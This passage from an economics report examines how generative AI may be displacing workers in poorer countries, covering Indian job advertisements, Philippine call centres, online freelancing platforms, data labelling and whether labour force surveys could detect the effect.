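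The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences to compare occupations before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Suppose that advertisements for call-centre agents rose from 100 to 120 a month after the release, while those for machine operators rose from 100 to 160. The researchers assume that both would have grown at the same rate without AI. Advertisements for agents are then 25 per cent lower than expected (120 / 160 = 0.75), even though they increased.

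The study does this for all occupations at once with the equation

log(y) = α + β × (After × Exposure) + occupation effect + month effect + error

where y is the number of listings for an occupation in a month and After is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards. The occupation effect removes permanent differences between, say, accountants and plumbers, and the month effect removes anything that hit all occupations equally. What remains, β, measures how much listings changed after the release for each additional unit of exposure.

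| Jobs compared | Change in listings after ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| The most exposed office jobs with the least complementarity | About 20% lower |
| Call-centre agents, relative to machine operators | 24% lower |
| Entry-level jobs as exposed as a software developer's, relative to those as exposed as an electrician's | 21% lower |
| More exposed jobs that require only secondary schooling, relative to less exposed ones | 24% lower |
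| The same comparison for jobs that require a degree | No clear change |
| Outsourcing-type office and IT jobs, relative to all others | 29% lower |

Listings for exposed jobs that AI strongly complements, such as lawyers and teachers, kept pace with other listings. The drop was largest in jobs AI could most easily do alone and among people early in their careers.

The World Bank's text reports the fall in the last row of the table as 35 per cent, but that figure is the coefficient in logarithms (−0.349), which corresponds to a fall of 29 per cent. Advertised pay in these outsourcing jobs fell by about 8 per cent relative to other jobs, though only 16 per cent of listings gave a salary.

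All these declines are relative. Listings for the most exposed jobs with low complementarity still grew by 41 per cent on average, against 96 per cent for the least exposed jobs. In *Jobs, AI, and Trade*, a slide presentation of the research, Ohnsorge (2026) refers to "job losses" among younger workers, but the listings show only that employers advertised fewer jobs than the comparison would predict.

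India's exports of technology services kept growing rapidly over the same period, so companies were selling more while advertising relatively fewer jobs. In the Philippines, hiring and sales had slowed together. If Indian firms are using AI to produce more per worker, some of the gains stay in India, and the firms may later expand. The World Bank warns that South Asian firms could lose their place in the supply chain if foreign clients automate the work instead. Rising exports suggest that this had not happened on a large scale by mid-2025.

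### Hiring at Indian technology firms

Net hiring in India's IT-BPM industry, meaning new staff minus those who leave, was expected to slow in 2026 but stay positive. The staffing company HAN Digital projected that the industry would add fewer than 70,000 workers between April and September 2026, compared with an estimated 95,000 in the same months of 2025, according to Angel One's *IT-BPM Hiring to Decline Over 26% in H1 FY27* (2026). The industry employs about 5.95 million people, so adding 70,000 would mean growth of about 1.2 per cent in half a year. The forecast comes from a company that sells recruitment services, and its industry-wide total combines firms that are growing with firms that are cutting staff.

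*Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), from the Indian government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, projects that India's technology sector could lose 1.5 million jobs by 2031 or gain up to 4 million. That ranges from a quarter fewer jobs than today to two thirds more. Even the worst case would be only about 0.2 per cent of India's labour force, in a country where graduate unemployment was high long before AI.

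### Shrinking worldwide, growing in Manila

Revelio Labs, whose workforce data come largely from online professional profiles, finds in its latest figures that call centres worldwide employ 5.3 per cent fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the past eight quarters, which had not happened in any earlier quarter in data going back to 2009. The Philippine association reports steady growth over the same years, and Slok writes that call-centre employment in the Philippines nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million.

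Both can be true, since the decline began in high-income countries. In an invented example, 6 million of 10 million call-centre workers are in rich countries and 4 million are elsewhere. If the rich countries lose 12 per cent of their jobs and the others gain 4.75 per cent, the total falls by 720,000 − 190,000 = 530,000, or 5.3 per cent. Offshore centres could be growing because companies are closing expensive ones at home, and the wage gap makes this pattern plausible.

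The explanation is incomplete, because Revelio also found that the number of call-centre workers in middle-income countries stalled or declined after ChatGPT, while other white-collar work kept growing. Before ChatGPT, it had moved in line with other office and administrative jobs. The Philippines may be doing better than its competitors, since an average across many countries can stagnate while one of them gains.

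The counts also cover different workers and periods. Slok's 2 million is close to the total for the whole Philippine industry, which includes software and other technical work. Contact centres and business process management together employ 1.68 million, some of whom process claims or accounts rather than take calls. Revelio's data run into 2026, when the decline was the steepest so far, but the latest Philippine totals are for 2025. A count based on online profiles may miss young agents who have never posted their job, and an industry association has an interest in showing growth.

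Most likely, the number of call-centre workers worldwide is falling slowly, the fall has been largest where wages are high, and the Philippines was still gaining jobs in 2025. The industry association IBPAP was aiming for a Philippine total of 1.97 million in 2026, according to the Daily Tribune's *IBPAP to tweak IT-BPM’s growth forecast* (2026). A total well below that would be the first sign that the decline had reached the Philippines.

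Slok attributes the growth to the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. Cheaper customer service could likewise lead companies to buy more of it, but this saves jobs only if demand grows at least as fast as each agent's output. In a 2025 study that Punongbayan cites, an AI assistant helped customer support agents resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour. If clients then order 20 per cent more work, employment rises by about 4 per cent (1.20 / 1.15 = 1.04). If they order 10 per cent more, it falls by about 4 per cent. This calculation assumes that a person still handles every problem. Where software resolves cases alone, demand has to grow much faster to keep the same number of people at work.

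### Other reasons for slower hiring

The timing of ChatGPT's release makes its effect on Indian hiring hard to isolate. Technology and outsourcing firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, when customers moved online, and many then had more staff than they needed. In March 2022, eight months before the release, the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, which made American companies more careful about spending on technology. Either overstaffing or higher rates could have reduced Indian hiring in late 2022 even without AI.

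The World Bank's method removes changes that affect all occupations equally, but these two changes probably hit software developers harder than electricians or teachers. The timing adds to the doubt, because listings dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few outsourcing firms could have reorganised their work around it. Among jobs with equal exposure, listings in the outsourcing sector were also still 23 per cent lower than those elsewhere, so exposure accounts for only about a quarter of the sector's shortfall. The rest could be due to a slump in demand for outsourcing, or to a kind of AI adoption that the index does not measure.

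Overstaffing would also explain why exports grew while hiring slowed, since a firm with idle programmers can take on new contracts without recruiting. AI would explain the same pattern, and comparing individual firms' headcounts with their use of AI could help to separate the two explanations.

Some evidence does support AI as the explanation. A study of Indian job advertisements from 2010 to 2019, cited by the World Bank, found that demand for AI skills reduced other hiring and pay offers in services even before the pandemic. The peak in Revelio's data came a year after ChatGPT's release, which is a more believable delay than a few weeks. Revelio also compared call centres with other office jobs in the same countries. Those other jobs kept growing, so a general slump in white-collar work is unlikely to explain the decline in call centres.

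American politics is a third possibility. The Keep Call Centers in America Bill, a bipartisan proposal in Congress, and proposals by the Federal Communications Commission aim to bring call-centre work back to the United States. Punongbayan suggests that clients may postpone expanding in the Philippines even before any rule takes effect. So far, though, call-centre employment has fallen first in the rich countries, the opposite of what a return of jobs would produce. The proposals may matter more for the forecast to 2028 than for the figures up to 2025.

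On balance, AI is the most convincing explanation for call centres falling behind other office work worldwide. It has probably contributed to weaker entry-level hiring in India, but how much is uncertain. In the Philippines, slower sales and an over-ambitious target explain most of what had happened by the end of 2025.

### Jobs that go missing while an industry grows

When an industry's growth slows, many people can miss out on office jobs even if no one is laid off. If Philippine outsourcing had kept growing at its 2023 rate of 8.2 per cent, it would add about 156,000 jobs in 2026. At the forecast 3.6 per cent, it would add about 68,000. AI may account for all, some or none of the difference of about 87,000 jobs.

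| | Fewer jobs | Share of the labour force |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 2026 growth compared with the 2023 pace | 87,000 | 0.16% |
| Philippines, worst case for 2028 compared with the best case | 290,000 | 0.5% |
| India, April to September 2026 compared with a year earlier | 25,000 | 0.004% |

If all 87,000 Filipinos searched full time, the unemployment rate would be 0.16 percentage points higher. If a third did and the rest sold food, helped relatives or stayed in college, it would be about 0.05 points higher. The rate changes by more than that in most months for unrelated reasons.

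The broader rates would not establish whether AI is displacing workers either, because no survey records the call-centre job that a 22-year-old stallholder in Cebu would otherwise have had. A call centre can shrink without dismissing anyone by not replacing agents who leave.

People who leave call centres usually remain employed. Among those whom Revelio could follow to another job, 10.8 per cent moved into technical support, customer success (helping clients make use of a product) or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. The losses visible in Revelio's data are mostly in pay, but the data are likely to miss many people who moved to informal work, because a food vendor has little reason to update an online profile.

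## What online freelancing shows so far

Freelancers on websites such as Upwork and Fiverr have no employer who could dismiss them. When clients turn to AI instead, the freelancers get fewer orders or lower prices. Researchers can follow this almost week by week, because job offers on the platforms are public and dated. In *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, a review of the evidence for the ILO, Merola, Ernst and colleagues (2026) found that platform data contain some of the clearest signs of AI replacing people. They cautioned that replacement may happen faster there than in ordinary jobs, because these markets are unusually flexible.

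### How the platforms work

On Upwork, a client posts a job, lists the skills it needs and offers a fixed price or an hourly rate. Freelancers then send proposals, or the client invites some of them to apply. On Fiverr, freelancers more often advertise a service at a set price. The jobs are usually small and range from data entry and logo design to writing software.

Clients are mostly in rich countries and freelancers mostly in poorer ones. On Freelancer.com, another large platform, 28 per cent of the people applying for English-language jobs in 2019 were from India, according to *Making Talk Cheap* (2025).

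Clients rate freelancers after each job, and good ratings bring more work, which brings more ratings. Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, notes that one well-placed profile can attract enough orders for a whole team, in a market where far more people want work than there are jobs. Ratings matter especially to people in poorer countries because good ratings offset clients' doubts about a worker's home country, according to *Who Gets Blamed for the Blackout?* (2026). A beginner in Dhaka or Nairobi has no ratings and often has little to compete on except price.

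### Who freelances online, and how surveys record them

The number of online freelancers is uncertain. *Working Without Borders*, a World Bank study (Datta and Chen 2023), estimated between 154 million and 435 million worldwide. The lower figure is based on counts of registered workers and website traffic. The higher one comes from an online survey in 17 countries and includes people who do such work only occasionally. It was the main job for about 132 million.

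Low-income and lower-middle-income countries accounted for 18 per cent of visits to the platforms, and upper-middle-income countries for another 22 per cent. Applying the 18 per cent to the two totals gives a very rough estimate of 28 million to 78 million workers in the poorer group, since visitors include clients and people who never get an order.

Many of these workers earn little. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) collected the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers for *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*. On average, a freelancer started a job every two to three months and earned around $200 a month.

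Labour force surveys usually record online freelancers as self-employed, and one paid hour in the week is enough for them to count as employed. Their work is also typically informal. About half of the gig workers in Datta and Chen's surveys, and three quarters of those in Nigeria, did not pay into a pension. Four in ten did gig work as a second activity. A schoolteacher who translates in the evenings would still count as employed through her school if she lost all her clients.

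Standard survey questions do not cover whether an order came through a platform, but some countries have added this. *Lessons from Online Gig Work in India and Indonesia* (Natarajan, Barua and colleagues, 2025) reports that Singapore counted gig workers in its 2023 labour force survey and that Australia has added a category for platform workers. The OECD reports that Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, ran a pilot in 2022. Earlier attempts went badly because interviewers struggled to explain what platform work was. The official estimates that *Measuring Platform Mediated Workers* (2019) collected from rich countries were mostly between 0.5 and 2 per cent, while the World Bank's range for the whole world is 4.4 to 12.5 per cent of the labour force. Differences in definition probably explain much of the gap, but it is too wide to track a fall in platform work through official figures.

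### What happened to orders after ChatGPT

The best-known studies use the same before-and-after comparison as the World Bank's work on South Asian job advertisements.

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) covers one large platform. Its data covered 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate fell 21 per cent relative to posts for jobs that need more manual skill. Posts for image work fell 17 per cent after image generators arrived. The decline was larger in types of work where more people had searched online for ways to use ChatGPT.

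With fewer job posts, freelancers competed more for each one. The remaining jobs were more complex and paid more, though some of that rise may only be because the cheapest jobs disappeared.

Hui and colleagues studied freelancers rather than job posts, comparing writers, editors and proofreaders with people in less affected occupations between January 2022 and April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, the first group's monthly jobs fell by 2 per cent and their earnings by 5.2 per cent. Designers and artists had seen almost identical falls after image generators appeared some months earlier. The similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence, since the falls happened at different times and to different people.

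The 2 per cent fall, though far smaller than the 21 per cent, is probably an understatement. Hui and colleagues measured jobs on a scale that resembles a logarithm but allows for months with no jobs. Results on that scale are not true percentages when most months are empty, as they were for most freelancers. In their separate estimates, which are easier to interpret, writers became about 10 per cent less likely to start any job in a given month, and those who did start one took 4.7 per cent fewer. Together, these amount to roughly 14 per cent fewer jobs per writer (0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86).

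The data also include only people whose profiles were still active in April 2023, so they omit writers who had already given up and closed their accounts. But Hui and colleagues could not see work outside Upwork that may have made up for some of the loss. They cite earlier research suggesting that few freelancers use several platforms.

Experience offered no protection. Freelancers with better records lost at least as much as others, and there were some signs that they lost more.

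Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, examined individual skills. They sorted more than 3 million job posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 groups of similar jobs, then classed each group by what ChatGPT could do at its release. They used an AI model to help with the classification and checked its answers by hand. In 12 groups, such as blog writing and translation, a client with no expertise could use ChatGPT to do the job about as well as a freelancer. In 59 groups, mostly technical work such as programming, ChatGPT could at least halve an expert's time. It helped little in the other 45.

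Job posts for the 12 replaceable groups fell by 7 per cent while other work grew. That left posts for these groups 25 per cent below the level expected from the comparison. The change varied greatly from group to group.

| Type of work | Change in posts, relative to unaffected work |
|---|---|
| "About Us" pages for websites | 59% lower |
| Property descriptions and similar writing | 52% lower |
| Translation of western European languages | 23% lower |
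| Machine learning | 24% higher |
| AI-powered chatbots | 179% higher |

The fall in replaceable work was concentrated in jobs of up to three weeks. In work where AI made experts faster, demand held up on average, but job posts seeking novices fell by about 15 per cent. The 25 per cent figure may be too low, because the "unaffected" groups include graphic design and illustration. ChatGPT could not produce images in 2022, but other tools could, and Demirci and colleagues found that image work was also falling.

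### The picture in 2026

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork, has the newest platform figures. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, content writing fell from about 1.8 to 1.3 per cent of Upwork's job posts, and data entry and transcription fell from about 1.4 to 1.1 per cent. The total number of posts has also been shrinking. Between early 2023 and early 2025, posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall.

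Web development lost the most, almost two percentage points. This reverses an earlier finding, described in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), that web developers completed more work and earned more after ChatGPT appeared. AI may assist a skill in one year and replace it a few years later. But mobile development gained 2.3 points over the same months, so some clients may have ordered apps instead of websites. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) examines whether customers now build their own software with AI coding tools, but its data, which include Upwork's and Fiverr's quarterly reports, are not enough to answer the question.

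Chin and colleagues also found that fixed-price jobs involving AI had budgets about 52 per cent higher than other jobs in the same category and month. Hourly rates were only about 1.5 per cent higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days. AI-related jobs are therefore bigger but pay little more per hour. OpenAI sells ChatGPT and Upwork earns money when clients hire, so both companies benefit from an optimistic reading. The report covers posted budgets and shares of posts, which do not show what the average freelancer now earns.

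*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises research by Yiu and others in which freelancers also bid on fewer jobs and on different ones, and some left the platform. Platform data don't show what happens to people after they leave.

### Do freelancers in poorer countries lose more?

None of these studies separates its results by the freelancer's country. Hui and colleagues divided freelancers by experience and past earnings. Teutloff and colleagues had a field for the country clients wanted freelancers to come from, but too many clients had left it blank.

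It is unclear whether low rates will protect freelancers in poorer countries from AI. They have so far helped Filipino call-centre agents, but a chatbot can write a product description for almost nothing, and no freelancer can undercut that and make a living. The short, simple orders that give beginners their start also seem to be disappearing fastest.

Natarajan and colleagues compared job posts in two poorer countries, India and Indonesia, before and after the new AI tools appeared. Posts for work that AI does well fell relative to posts for work it does badly, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in four (p = 0.265), so the test neither shows an effect nor rules one out. In interviews, a few freelancers reported less demand for simple tasks. Many Indian freelancers also found clients by word of mouth, so platform data would miss part of their work.

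Latif surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi, Kenya, between January and July 2024 and interviewed 20 of them. He asked how worried they were about losing work to AI, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). He also built a model that scored how much AI threatened livelihoods in each occupation, from 0 to 1.

| Occupation | Average worry (0 to 4) | Vulnerability in the model (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
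| Writing | 2.44 | 0.05 |
| Web and software development | 2.00 | 0.37 |
| Virtual assistance | 1.76 | 0.21 |
| Transcription | 1.28 | 0.23 |

The writers were the most worried, although the model rated them the safest. The model counted it as a benefit that AI speeds up unpaid tasks such as writing proposals, which Latif estimates make up about 35 per cent of a writer's work. But the time saved only helps writers if there are orders to win. Writing jobs fell sharply in the platform studies, which suggests that the writers' view of the threat was more accurate than the model's rating.

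Overall, the freelancers were moderately worried. Latif thinks those with established clients felt secure, and those who had more control over their work were more confident of finding enough of it. But he recruited people who were still freelancing, so he would have missed anyone who had already given up.

### The adoption bind

The most detailed account from a poorer country is Hasan's *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work. Sixteen said it was replacing freelance work, including thirteen who used it themselves.

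Of the sixteen who saw replacement, eleven thought it was happening to someone else. They said AI threatened beginners and people who did not update their skills, or only basic tasks, or other kinds of work. One web developer thought graphic designers and writers were in trouble but that his own field was in demand. The other five talked about work they used to do themselves.

Hasan calls their situation an "adoption bind". Each freelancer adopts AI to stay ahead of those it replaces. A designer who finishes a logo in an hour while her rivals need a day can take more orders at the old price. Once her rivals and clients have the same tools, everyone sees a logo as an hour's work, and the price falls. Giving up AI would not help her, because she would work more slowly for the same low price. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) warns that freelancers under this pressure may also rely on AI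 so heavily that they stop learning the skills they need.

One of Hasan's interviewees, who had moved from graphic design to academic writing, said his circle had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but designers now charged one to three dollars. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template services such as Canva. AI is therefore not the only cause of the fall in logo prices, though it probably makes it easier for newcomers to enter the market.

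Clients can also use AI to bargain without using it for the job. Israt Jahan (a pseudonym), who does search engine optimisation and social media marketing while caring for her sick mother, said clients sometimes offered less than she asked. When she questioned this, they told her, "I can do this with AI, too." It made no difference whether they really could. Exposure scores measure what AI can do, so they miss losses that come from what clients believe it can do.

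Other clients start the work themselves. A web developer told Hasan that clients often build 60 to 70 per cent of a software project with AI before getting stuck, and that finishing it takes a fairly senior developer. Beginners lose the easier work they used to learn from.

Thirty interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Only three freelancers described pressure on prices directly, and none of the 30 said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Hasan recruited through his own contacts and Facebook groups, 25 of the 30 were students, and everything about clients comes from the freelancers. An AI model first classified the answers, and Hasan alone checked them all, changing six of 96. He presents the bind as an idea to test, and suggests using platform data to track the price of the same task over time and the share of jobs that go to new accounts.

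### A freelancer who loses two thirds of her income

A hypothetical freelancer in Nairobi writes product descriptions for foreign shops, and each order takes her five hours. Then her orders halve and the price per order falls by a third.

| | Before | After | After, if she also uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders a month | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Price per order | $12 | $8 | $8 |
| Monthly income | $360 | $120 | $120 |
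| Hours per order | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Paid hours a week | 35 | 17 | 10 |
| Pay per hour | $2.40 | $1.60 | $2.67 |
| Status in a labour force survey | Employed | Employed | Employed |

With half the orders at two thirds of the price, she earns a third of her former income. She is still employed, so the unemployment rate does not change. With AI, her hourly pay is higher than before, so a statistician who looked only at that would conclude that she was doing better. To earn $360 a month again at the new price, she would need 45 orders, three times as many as she now gets, and she would be competing for them with every other writer who has the same tools.

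How she describes her week determines whether she is included in the rates that count people short of hours. If she spends her free hours writing proposals and reports them as work, she may not seem short of hours.

Her case is less extreme than it looks. A freelancer in Indonesia told Natarajan and colleagues that local clients might pay $200 to $300 for a task that foreign clients would pay $600 to $900 for. At those rates, someone who replaced all her foreign clients with the same number of local ones would also lose about two thirds of her income.

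Losing many more orders could change her employment status. At 15 orders a month, she does at least an hour of paid work almost every week, but at one a month, she would do none in most weeks. She might then count as unemployed, or still as employed if the survey treats this as a slow period for her business. The headline rate would rise, if at all, only after she had lost nearly all her income.

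### Labelling data for AI

AI also creates work in poorer countries. Companies that build AI models pay people to label images, rate a chatbot's answers and mark harmful text so that models learn to avoid it. Natarajan and colleagues report that online demand for clerical and data-entry work, which includes labelling, rose between 2020 and 2021. According to *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026), the number of people in poorer countries who train models has kept growing, and their conditions have worsened.

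The pay is low. The same paper describes workers in Kenya, Uganda and India who worked nine-hour shifts for $2 an hour, without psychological support, labelling violent and sexual material for OpenAI, including descriptions of child abuse. *Data Enrichment Work and AI Labor in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) puts the Kenyan rate at less than $2 an hour.

Data labelling is also insecure work, because a developer can stop ordering labels once it has enough or software can produce them. There are few good figures on how often contracts end or what the labellers do afterwards.

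If the writer in Nairobi took a labelling job at $2 an hour, she would earn $396 a month for working 22 nine-hour days. That is slightly more than the $360 she used to earn, but she would work about a third more hours, and the work would be much more distressing. A survey that asked only about her job and monthly earnings would record an improvement.

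## Which measures would detect displacement

Labour force surveys cover only a sample of households, so the published unemployment rate moves a little between rounds even when actual unemployment hasn't changed. Displacement is detectable only if it moves a measure by more than sampling variation alone would.

### The size of the effect and the margin of error

Suppose a country has a labour force of 40 million, of whom 2 million are unemployed, an unemployment rate of 5.0 per cent. The World Bank estimates that AI could automate 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, which would be 1.71 million of this country's 38 million jobs. If employers cut a fifth of those within a year, 342,000 people lose their work.

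If all 342,000 displaced workers search for new jobs and do no other work, unemployment rises by 0.86 percentage points to 5.86 per cent, or 2.342 million people. If only a fifth of them do so and the rest take informal work, unemployment rises by 68,400 people, or 0.17 percentage points.

The statistics office has 50,000 respondents in the labour force and draws a new sample each round. Its margin of error takes four steps to work out:

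1. If the office chose people entirely at random, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the sample's rate and the true one, would be √(0.05 × 0.95 / 50,000) = 0.00097, or 0.097 points.
2. To save travel, interviewers visit several households on the same street. Neighbours tend to be alike, so ten interviews on one street are less informative than ten spread across the country. A design effect of 2 means that this doubles the variance, the square of the standard error. The standard error becomes 0.097 × √2 = 0.138 points.
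3. Both rounds contain errors. When the samples are independent the variances add up, so the standard error of the change is 0.138 × √2 = 0.195 points.
4. Chance alone produces a change of less than 1.96 standard errors 95 times out of 100. The margin of error is therefore 1.96 × 0.195 = 0.38 points.

If every displaced person became unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by 0.86 points, more than twice the margin of error. A rise of 0.17 points would be less than half the margin. The office would need about 250,000 respondents per round to reduce the margin to 0.17 points, and even then it would detect a true rise of that size only about half the time. With 10,000 respondents, the margin is 0.85 points, about as large as the 0.86-point rise. Offices that interview some of the same households in both rounds have a smaller margin because part of the error cancels out.

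The margin of error covers only sampling error. Harvests, prices and elections also move unemployment, as when the Philippine rate rose by 1.1 points in a single month. A rise of 0.86 points would show that unemployment had increased, but not that AI had caused the increase.

### Many countries have no second round

The calculation assumes two comparable surveys. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Eroding Participation in Labor Force Surveys*, Fotopoulou, Kejji and colleagues (2026) checked how often countries publish labour data.

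| IMF country group | Publish monthly or quarterly |
|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 38 of 40 |
| Emerging markets | 55 of 85 |
| Low-income countries | 10 of 70 |

In the low-income group, 62 per cent of countries had no data. Only 11 per cent of African countries published within 90 days. The counts come from a commercial database that may miss some national releases, and the IMF's low-income group includes many more countries than the World Bank's.

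Frequent surveys tend to leave out informal employment, which matters most for detecting displacement in these economies. The OECD (2026) describes annual surveys as the usual source for long-term questions such as trends in informal employment.

International development aid fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, according to the UN Statistics Division's *SDG monitoring in the AI era*, which forecasts further cuts in 2026. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 15 per cent of countries reported full funding for their national statistical plans.

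From May to September 2025, the UN-backed Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys asked the statistics offices of 130 low- and middle-income countries about funding cuts for *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025). Of the 65 offices that gave usable answers, 45 reported less funding since January, including all 11 from low-income countries. The cuts affected 181 surveys, including labour force surveys. Offices cancelled about one in six of these surveys and delayed about three in ten. These shares are rough because only about half of the 130 offices replied, and those with problems may have been more likely to answer.

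New surveys are expensive for poor countries but inexpensive relative to aid budgets. *Costing Household Surveys for Monitoring Progress Toward Ending Extreme Poverty*, a World Bank paper by Kilic, Serajuddin and colleagues, estimated that 390 household surveys in the 78 poorest countries between 2016 and 2030 would cost $945 million, or about $2.4 million per survey, including technical help. At the planned rate of one survey every three years, a country would have only two or three surveys between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2028.

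Changing a survey's questions can also produce results that look like displacement. The World Bank describes an experiment in Tanzania that compared a detailed set of questions about work with a short one. The short version, which left out the screening questions, produced lower estimates of women's participation and of wage employment for both sexes. A statistics office that shortens its questionnaire could therefore report a fall in wage jobs when none had occurred.

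### What a finding of no effect rules out

Merola and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that large-scale displacement by generative AI remained limited. Their review's representative surveys of workers and firms come from Australia, Denmark, Germany, Korea, Kuwait, the United Kingdom and the United States, all high-income countries. Its strongest evidence of no effect is a study of Danish government registers, which detected no change in earnings or recorded hours within two years of ChatGPT's release. The study relied on registers that cover the whole workforce, so it cannot be repeated in a country where most workers have no payslip.

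The review also suggests why effects may be slow to appear. Korean workers who used AI saved an average of 3.8 per cent of their working time, but they spent much of that time on breaks or other tasks, and few produced more. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four rich countries, more than 80 per cent of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years.

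A study that finds no clear effect may still be compatible with a large one if its margin of error is wide. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) calculates that margin for two American comparisons of occupations more and less exposed to AI. Its benchmark is an extreme case in which employers cut an hour of employment for every hour that AI saves.

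In one comparison, workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations spend about 11.2 percentage points more of their time using AI than workers in the least exposed quarter. Surveys suggest that each hour of AI use saves about 0.35 hours. If employers cut jobs in proportion to the time saved, employment in the most exposed group would fall by about 3.9 per cent relative to the least exposed group (0.35 × 11.2). The employment data are compatible with a relative fall of up to 4.9 per cent, so employers could have turned all the time saved into job cuts without the study reporting a clear effect.

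Meng and Chen report the largest fall in employment per unit of AI time that the data allow. It is 0.45 for this comparison, against a benchmark of 0.35, and 0.39 for the second, against a benchmark of 0.36. One variant of the second comparison seemed to exclude the extreme case until they raised the number of random draws in their simulation from 499 to nearly two million.

The method assumes that AI use rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score. If use rose more than about 10 per cent more steeply than that, the second comparison would exclude the extreme case. But across 22 broad occupational groups, use rose much less steeply, which would make the studies even less informative. Meng and Chen ask organisations that track AI use to publish hours by occupation, so that researchers no longer have to assume the relationship.

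From late 2024 to mid-2026, employed Americans spent between 4.1 and 6.3 per cent of their working hours using AI. In countries where people use AI less and surveys are smaller, a finding of no effect would rule out even less than it would in the United States.

### The alternatives compared

| Measure | What it adds to the headline rate | What it leaves out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LU2 to LU4 | People short of hours, and people who have stopped looking | Long hours at low pay | A few survey questions |
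| Formal jobs in exposed occupations | Office jobs lost, whatever the workers do next | Freelancers, and where people went | Detailed coding of occupations |
| Hires of people under 25 | Jobs that employers no longer fill | What the young people do instead | Low if records exist |
| Panels that follow people | Moves between formal and informal work | People who move away | High, because interviewers must trace people |
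| Payroll and social-security records | Monthly counts of registered jobs | All informal work | Low to collect, but needs legal access |
| Job advertisements | Employers' plans, within days | Hiring by word of mouth | Low, but private firms own the data |
| Platform prices | Falling pay for freelancers | Work arranged elsewhere | Low if platforms cooperate |
| Earnings questions for the self-employed | Lower pay without job loss | Little in principle, but answers are unreliable | Longer interviews |

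The broader rates are an obvious place to start, since many surveys already collect the answers needed to calculate them. But they have wider margins of error because they cover larger shares of the population. The invented country makes it possible to weigh the two effects. Suppose it has the same proportions of underemployed and discouraged people as the town of 1,000, that the 342,000 displaced workers divide equally among the six outcomes described there, from selling phone credit to caring for a parent, and that all the jobs at risk are formal.

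| | Before | After | Change in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LU1 (unemployment rate) | 5.0% | 5.2% | +0.16 | ±0.38 |
| LU2 | 15.0% | 15.5% | +0.47 | ±0.63 |
| LU3 | 12.3% | 12.6% | +0.28 | ±0.55 |
| LU4 | 21.5% | 22.1% | +0.56 | ±0.69 |
| Formal jobs in exposed occupations, as a share of all employment | 4.5% | 3.6% | −0.88 | ±0.37 |

LU4 does better than the headline rate, but its change is still within the margin of error. Only the last measure, the count of formal jobs, shows a clear change, at more than twice its margin of error. It counts the jobs that disappeared, so it does not depend on what the former workers do next or tell an interviewer. Since informal workers are much less exposed to AI, it also covers most of the people at risk.

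The formal share of an occupation can stay the same while the occupation loses jobs. If an occupation has 80 formal and 20 informal workers and loses a fifth of each, its formal share stays at 80 per cent. Statisticians should therefore compare the number of formal jobs in exposed occupations with total employment or with the number of other formal jobs.

If employers removed the jobs over five years instead of one, the last measure would fall by about 0.18 points a year, and the total fall would exceed its margin of error after a little more than two years. The change in LU4 would still be within its margin of error after five years.

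### Hiring and payroll records

Surveys can count formal jobs, but the records that employers file for tax or social security cover far more workers and can also show hiring by age. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses hiring by age to examine the American labour market. Its data come from the payroll company ADP and cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026.

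Total employment in these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no widespread displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. It arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left. Base pay hardly adjusted.

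A gap of that size would be hard to detect with an ordinary survey in a poor country. In the invented country, about 2,140 of the employed respondents have jobs at risk. If an eighth of them are under 25, that group has about 267 people, and the margin of error on a change in their number is about 24 per cent. Records are therefore the better source for this indicator.

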